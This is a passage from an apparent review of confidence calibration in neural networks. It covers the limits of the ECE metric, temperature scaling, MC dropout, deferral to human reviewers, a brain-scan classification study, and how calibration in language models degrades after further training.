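All these comparisons depend on the ECE, which has faults. First, binning can hide errors. Suppose a bin holds 100 answers. Fifty have confidence 0.81, and 46 of them are right. The other fifty have confidence 0.85, and 37 of them are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.83, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every confidence in it is off by 0.11.

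In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured calibration error. They then recalibrated an ImageNet classifier and measured its error with more and more bins. With 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues used, the error seemed to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. Corrected networks are therefore less well calibrated than the published figures suggest.

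Finer bins cause the opposite problem when data are limited. In a bin of 100 answers with a true accuracy of 0.8, the observed accuracy is typically off by about 0.03 by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier gets a positive ECE. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, showed that this bias is larger for less accurate models. In one family of networks, after temperature scaling, the more accurate networks looked better or worse calibrated than the others depending on the number of bins. Neither bias is nearly large enough to explain a gap like 16.53% against 4.85%, but a difference such as 0.54% against 0.58%, which separates two of the binning methods on CIFAR-10, means very little.

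The ECE also measures calibration only for the top answer. Kumar and colleagues imagine a model that assigns 50% to a benign tumour, 10% to an aggressive cancer and 40% to a list of other conditions. The ECE uses only the 50%, but the patient may care most about the 10%. They also cite measurements across all classes, where vector scaling beat temperature scaling even though it did worse on the top answer.

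Finally, the usual calculation assumes that each case has one true label. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes that temperature scaling and its main alternatives all make this assumption. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) tested how much it matters on CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by about 51 people, and on sentence pairs, each with 100 human judgments of whether one sentence follows from the other. Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary single labels and another to the spread of human answers, then compared the two by the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the human ones. The difference was only 0.002 to 0.003 for images, on scores of around 0.14, but 0.045 to 0.134 for sentence pairs.

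The image result is reassuring for the 2017 findings, at least for pictures on which people mostly agree. The language result is harder to interpret because, on half of the sentence data, the temperature fitted to human answers also gave a far lower ordinary ECE (0.041 against 0.241 for one model). A difference in labels alone should not cause such a gap. Part of it probably comes from distribution shift, in that the sentence pairs used to fit the ordinary temperature were easier than the ambiguous ones in the test.

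Researchers have proposed several fixes. Kumar and colleagues subtract an estimate of the chance error in each bin. They also suggest fitting a smooth correction and then rounding its output to a limited set of values, which makes the remaining error measurable. As *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains, smooth ECE works without bins by averaging the difference between outcome and confidence over answers with similar confidence, giving nearer ones more weight. The method sets the width of this average equal to the resulting error, so the user does not have to choose it.

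Smooth ECE still ignores sharpness, the degree to which a model's confidences separate likely successes from likely failures. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that this made it hard to choose between two correction methods from their smooth ECE plots. Log loss and the Brier score reflect both calibration and sharpness, and *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments, argues for judging corrections by how much they improve such scores. This seems safer for comparing methods, since a correction can't score well by giving every answer the same confidence. The ECE is still useful for showing how far off confidence is.

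Another repair is to fit the temperature differently. In *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021) let each answer count partly towards several neighbouring bins, which makes the ECE smooth enough to minimise directly. In their tests, fitting T this way gave better calibration than fitting it to log loss. In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026) got mixed results with the same idea on ImageNet. A single temperature fitted to the soft ECE did worse than one fitted to log loss for a ResNet (3.16% against 2.04%) but better for a newer type of network (3.10% against 3.73%).

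### Are image classifiers still overconfident?

By 2021 the trend that Guo and colleagues had described seemed to be over. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models from 16 families and found that some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated. These included Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. Most earlier networks were convolutional, which slide small filters across the image. Larger models within a family still tended to have a slightly higher ECE, but they also made fewer errors.

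The amount of training data did not explain the improvement. When Minderer and colleagues increased the training data for one type of ResNet from 1.3 million to 12.8 million and then 300 million images, its ECE after temperature scaling stayed between 0.018 and 0.019. They suspected that the improvement came from the architecture. They also asked whether to choose a more accurate model or a better calibrated one. In a simulation where the model could decline to answer for a fixed penalty, the more accurate model had a lower total penalty unless it declined more than 70% of cases.

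Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer models with three older ones on ImageNet and found that calibration had worsened again, this time because the newer models were underconfident. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with some features borrowed from transformers, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling, which adjusts only one number, still reduced these ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021.

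Hekler and colleagues did not test what causes the underconfidence, but they mention heavier regularisation (measures against overfitting) and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) as possible causes. This would fit the 2017 account, because if too little regularisation makes networks overconfident, a lot of it might well make them underconfident.

Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident matters when the data change. Hekler and colleagues fitted temperatures on clean images and applied them to images with added noise, blur or fog at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell faster than confidence. This cancelled some of the newer models' underconfidence, so their ECE without temperature scaling fell as the images got worse. Temperature scaling had already removed that underconfidence, and for EVA, a recent transformer, it raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth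 level and by 0.034 at the fifth.

By contrast, correction still helped the older ResNet and Vision Transformer on two sets of new photographs. A plausible reason is that an overconfident model needs a temperature above 1, which lowers its confidence, and confidence should also be lower on shifted data, whereas an underconfident model needs a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence when the shift requires lowering it. Anyone using temperature scaling on a recent model should therefore check whether the fitted temperature is above or below 1 before relying on it under different conditions.

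The ImageNet results don't carry over to medicine, either. On four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found the convolutional networks better calibrated than the transformers, whether new or old. On three of the four sets, temperature scaling also helped less than it had on ImageNet.

Results from 2026 suggest that a single temperature is no longer enough for some models. Guo, Tao and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced ResNet-50's calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 17.53% to 5.61%, but reduced a Vision Transformer's error on ImageNet only from 5.62% to 3.60%. Images with similar confidence needed different corrections, depending on the gap between their two largest logits. The researchers therefore trained a 49-parameter network to choose a temperature for each image from that gap, which reduced the Vision Transformer's error to 0.48%.

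That figure comes partly from fitting the tiny network to a smoothed form of the ECE and then judging it by the ECE. When they fitted it by log loss instead, the result was 3.62%, hardly better than with a single temperature. Log loss can improve while calibration worsens. In one of their training runs, log loss fell by 15% while the ECE rose by 8%.

Overconfidence persists in some areas of computer vision. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) tested seven models that estimate three-dimensional scenes from images, on 13 datasets. All seven were overconfident wherever the data allowed a check, especially where their confidence was highest, and longer training didn't help. Fitting two constants for each model and dataset corrected most of the calibration error and left the ranking unchanged. The correction was accurate only for each dataset as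 a whole, because prediction errors were more widely spread in some scenes than in others, and identifying those scenes required labels.

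## How the two papers are cited and used in arguments about reliability

Researchers still cite both papers, although later work has qualified many of their findings. Paper Digest uses citations in research papers and granted patents to produce the ranking behind its *Certificate of Recognition* (2026). The March 2026 edition ranked Gal and Ghahramani first among papers from ICML 2016 and Guo and colleagues fifth among those from ICML 2017.

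Gal and Ghahramani's paper was eligible for the 2026 Test of Time Award, as was every paper from ICML 2016, but the award went to *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues, which is second in the Paper Digest ranking. According to *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), leading researchers in each field gave their views on a shortlist of eight papers chosen for their citations and reputation. Kilian Weinberger, a programme chair in 2016, ran the process. He also co-wrote the calibration paper, which was not eligible because it dates from 2017.

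### From a score to a reliable system

People who cite these papers in support of a system's reliability usually argue from three premises: the model gives a score with each answer, the score tracks the chance of error on the inputs the system will receive, and the system defers when the score is low, so that somebody catches the likely mistakes.

In software engineering, the component that decides when to defer is called a supervisor, the term Weiss and Tonella (2022) use in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*. It accepts a prediction only if the network's uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise it starts a fallback, such as stopping a car at the roadside, asking the user for more information or passing a scan to a doctor. Their definition of a suitable uncertainty score requires only that it rise with the likelihood of error, so the score must rank predictions by that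 likelihood but need not be calibrated.

Arguments about reliability cite Gal and Ghahramani (2016) mainly for the premise that a network can provide an uncertainty score, which anyone with a dropout network can get without retraining. Interpreting that score as Bayesian uncertainty also requires assuming that dropout's distribution over weights is close to the posterior. The one-layer example and the gap experiments are reasons to doubt this assumption.

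Guo and colleagues support part of the premise about tracking error by showing that a softmax score can match accuracy on average after correction on held-out data. They assume that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution, but the argument holds only if the score works on whatever inputs arrive later. In the abstract, they call temperature scaling surprisingly effective "on most datasets", which is a more careful claim than many citations of the paper make. Neither paper tests the premise about deferral, which is partly a claim about the people or systems that take over.

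The confidence score determines which cases a system should send to a human. Suppose an error costs $10 and a human review costs $1. If the model is right with probability p, accepting its answer costs $10 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than $1 only when p is above 0.9. If the model's confidence equals p, the system should therefore send every case with confidence below 0.9 to a human.

Now suppose the model gives a group of cases a confidence of 0.95 but gets only 80% of them right. The rule accepts them all because the expected cost is 0.5 each, but the actual cost averages 2. Accepting a thousand such cases costs 2,000, while reviewing them all would have cost 1,000. Temperature scaling could correct this overconfidence if the held-out data contained the same problem. If the held-out cases were easier and the model got 95% of them right, the fit would not reveal the problem.

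The threshold also depends on the reviewer's error rate, which the example has so far assumed to be zero. If the reviewer gets 5% of the deferred cases wrong, the expected cost of a review is 1.5, and the system should accept answers with a confidence of at least 0.85. Deferred cases are often the hard ones, so a reviewer's error rate on ordinary cases may well underestimate the rate on deferred ones.

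### Safety writing

Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal opened *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) with the first fatal crash involving an assisted-driving system, in May 2016. The car's perception system had mistaken the white side of a trailer for bright sky. Their second example was an image classifier that labelled two Black people as gorillas. Kendall and Gal wrote that both systems might have made better decisions, and would likely have avoided disaster, if they had been able to assign high uncertainty to their mistakes.

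This claim is conditional, and its first half is untested for the crash because nobody ran MC dropout on the images from that car. Kendall and Gal tested a network that labels the parts of a scene and estimates depth, using MC dropout for the epistemic uncertainty and a learned noise term for the aleatoric. The epistemic uncertainty shrank with more training data and grew when they tested the network on a different dataset. This is some evidence that MC dropout's uncertainty estimate rises on unfamiliar scenes, but it falls far short of showing that it would have risen for that trailer.

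The crash is also an awkward example for deferral, because the car already had a human driver whose job was to take over. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2017) attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. A warning might have got the driver's attention in time, or the car might have braked by itself, but both depend on much more than the quality of an uncertainty estimate.

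Weiss and Tonella use a similar pair of examples, a self-driving car that failed to recognise an overturned truck and the same kind of labelling error. They overstate the benefit of a supervisor when they claim that it keeps a network's faults from becoming failures of the whole system. A supervisor stops only the faults that come with high uncertainty, so it misses errors made with high confidence. They do point out that researchers mostly evaluate supervisors on the network's errors, even though the purpose is to prevent system failures, and the two do not always coincide.

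Research agendas for AI safety use the idea more modestly. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and three co-authors, treats calibration as part of monitoring, because human operators need to know when to trust a model and when to override it. The paper presents calibration as unfinished work, and calls for models that stay calibrated on data unlike their training data and can attach calibrated confidences to free-form answers. It would be a mistake to cite this agenda as evidence that calibrated models are safe, since it lists problems that would have to be solved before that claim could be supported.

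### When the data change

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues, was the most direct early test of the premise that uncertainty tracks error. They compared MC dropout, temperature scaling and several other methods on the same tasks, first on ordinary test data and then on increasingly altered versions of it. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 16 kinds of alteration, such as blur and noise, each at five levels of intensity. They also tested the methods on handwritten digits, text and predictions of ad clicks.

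Another method was the deep ensemble, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had proposed in 2017. It pools separately trained networks, and it handled the gap in the training data better than MC dropout did.

Every method got worse as the alterations grew stronger. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on ordinary and slightly altered test data, but methods that allowed for epistemic uncertainty did clearly better as the alterations increased. Good calibration on ordinary data did not reliably predict good calibration on altered data. Deep ensembles did best on most tasks, and about five networks gave most of the benefit.

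The result is consistent with how each method works. Temperature scaling divides the logits by the same number for every input, so only the logits themselves can reflect that an input is unusual. Ensemble members can make different predictions on such an input, but they can also all be wrong in the same way, which is presumably why ensembles deteriorated too.

The networks in that 2019 comparison are now old. Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that the newer image models of the time lost less calibration under shift. Shift still matters, though, because in tests by Hekler and colleagues, temperature scaling left some newer models worse calibrated on degraded images. As the 2019 comparison concluded, a calibration figure measured on one kind of data is weak evidence about calibration on another.

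### A brain tumour study

Medicine is the standard example of deferral, and a July 2026 study uses both methods for it. Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, trained two image networks, a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer, to classify brain scans as showing one of three kinds of tumour or no tumour. The network was meant to handle most scans and pass the most uncertain ones to a radiologist.

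An earlier version of the project had a separate output meant to predict the network's confidence. Within a few rounds of training, it gave almost the same value for every scan, whether the network had classified the scan correctly or not. The accuracy reported for that version, 98.9%, was inflated because nearly half of the 7,200 images belonged to groups of near-duplicates, and a random split had put copies of the same picture in both the training and test sets. Sharma then kept each group on one side of the split and trained each network five times with different random seeds. Both networks were about 96% accurate on the 1,112 test images.

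Both networks were underconfident. Their accuracy averaged 96%, and an ECE of about 0.07 implies that their average confidence was about seven points below their accuracy, at roughly 89%. Sharma fitted a temperature to the ordinary softmax outputs, with dropout off, and the fitted values averaged 0.62. The ECE fell from 0.066 to 0.020 for the Vision Transformer and from 0.072 to 0.016 for the ResNet.

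The likely cause, which Sharma also suggests, is a training technique called label smoothing. It trains the network to give the right class a probability slightly below 1. With four classes and the setting Sharma chose, the usual form of label smoothing gives a target of 0.925. A network that learned to match this target exactly would be underconfident at 96% accuracy.

Mattei and Loureiro trace the method to David Cox, who in 1958 used the inverse of the fitted temperature, 1/T, to test whether predictions of a binary outcome were calibrated. Variants of the test are still common in medical research. Cox interpreted a value above 1 to mean that the probabilities follow the right pattern but "do not vary enough". For the brain scans, 1/T is about 1.6.

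The correction can change decisions made with a fixed threshold. If only two classes are plausible for a scan and the confidence is 0.85, a temperature of 0.62 raises the confidence to 0.94. Under the cost rule with a cut-off of 0.9, the scan would go to the radiologist without the correction but not with it. If the corrected figure is right, the review would have cost 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.6.

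Sharma, however, ranked the scans for deferral by the entropy of the average prediction over 20 MC dropout passes, not by the corrected confidences. Deferring the most uncertain 5% raised accuracy on the rest to 98%. For the Vision Transformer, that means deferring about 56 scans and catching about 21 of 43 errors, compared with about two if the scans were chosen at random. With the costs used earlier, and assuming the radiologist makes no mistakes, the total cost would fall from about 430 to about 270.

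That is a real gain, but half of the errors were still among the scans that the system accepted. The network was fairly certain of its answers in these cases, so the radiologist would have to look at many more scans to find more of the errors.

The study can't show that MC dropout was responsible for the gain, because it does not report results for deferring by plain softmax confidence. The failure of the separate confidence output does not show that plain softmax confidence would also have failed, and in the wider tests by Jaeger and colleagues plain softmax confidence did best overall. The study's conclusion also calls the MC dropout uncertainty "calibrated", which its numbers do not support. With dropout on, the ECE was 0.070 for the Vision Transformer and 0.074 for the ResNet, slightly higher than with dropout off. One would expect this increase, since averaging over random passes tends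 to lower confidence, which was already too low.

The separate training runs illustrate why calibration and ranking need separate checks. Two of the ResNets had the same accuracy, 96.49%, and almost the same ECE, 0.068 and 0.073. Sharma also measured the error rate among accepted scans, averaged as the share accepted rises from almost none to all. It was 0.020 for the network with the lower ECE and 0.003 for the other. A hospital that looked only at accuracy and ECE would have had no reason to prefer the second network, even though its average error rate was about one-seventh of the first's.

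These results all come from a single public collection of images. Sharma planned a test on unfamiliar images but had no suitable set. The data also have no patient identifiers, so different slices from the same patient may still be on both sides of the split. Sharma notes that this could make both the uncertainty estimates and the accuracy look better than they are. If the network were less accurate on scans from another hospital, the temperature of 0.62 would raise its confidence when it should be lowered, as happened with the underconfident models on degraded photographs.

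### Language models

A language model is also a kind of classifier. It writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step its softmax gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. One can therefore check whether the tokens it gives a probability of 0.8 come next 80% of the time. Mattei and Loureiro call this next-token calibration and distinguish it from semantic calibration, which concerns whether the answer to a question is right.

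The two differ because the same answer can be worded in many ways. A model asked for the capital of Australia might assign a probability of 0.5 to "Canberra" as the first token, 0.3 to "The" and 0.2 to "It", and still give the same correct answer every time.

Researchers have tried several ways around this. One is to prompt the model to estimate how likely its answer is to be right, though Mbacke and colleagues note that these estimates tend to be overconfident. Another is to have the model answer the same question many times and measure how much the answers agree. In one well-known version, researchers group the answers by meaning and calculate the entropy over the groups. If seven of ten answers are Canberra and three are Sydney, the entropy is 0.88 bits, regardless of wording.

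Sampling several answers from a language model and measuring their spread is a lot like MC dropout. But the randomness usually comes from the choice of words, while the weights stay the same, so there is no posterior to sample from, even in theory. Some methods do vary the weights, for example by fine-tuning several versions of a model, and others reword the question. None of these methods helps when the model makes the same mistake every time, because ten identical answers have an entropy of zero even if they are wrong.

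Training after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, can damage calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early example on multiple-choice exam questions, where the model's probabilities for the answer letters serve as its confidence. The ECE rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after further training to make the model follow instructions and suit people's preferences. That training included reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people like and does not necessarily favour accurate probabilities.

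More recent work extends this to the meaning of whole answers. Mattei and Loureiro report that Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) found language models fairly well calibrated after pretraining, both for the next token and for answers to questions, but that reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, make calibration worse. Chain-of-thought reasoning plausibly does this because the final answer depends on the written steps. Once the model has written a mistaken calculation, it may assign a probability near 1 to the answer that follows from it.

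These exceptions matter because nearly all the models people use have had further training, and many of them reason at length. Good calibration in a pretrained model is therefore only weak evidence that the product built from it is well calibrated.

Temperature also causes confusion. Mattei and Loureiro point out that the technical reports for GPT-4, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral all mention it. In language models, temperature is mostly a setting that users adjust by hand to make the text more or less varied. The formula is the same one Guo and colleagues used, but no one has fitted the number to labelled data, so its presence does not show that anyone has calibrated the model. Some researchers do fit a temperature to correct a language model's confidence, but that is a separate use and needs its own evidence.

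Mbacke and colleagues use a different method to get calibrated answers, which works for models whose logits are not available. They start with questions on which someone has already marked the model's answers as right or wrong. For each new question, they find the most similar marked questions and calculate how often the model got them right. A small classifier then combines this record with existing uncertainty scores to predict the probability that the new answer is correct. Across the datasets and models they tried, the classifier consistently did better than the uncertainty scores alone.

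The approach makes sense, since anyone who deploys a model responsibly has to collect such data anyway. It also depends on a new form of the 2017 paper's assumption, because the record of old questions is informative only if new ones resemble them. The classifier's input includes how similar the nearest old questions are, so it can learn to rely on them less when they are far away. But it has to learn this from the marked questions too, and few of those may be really unfamiliar.
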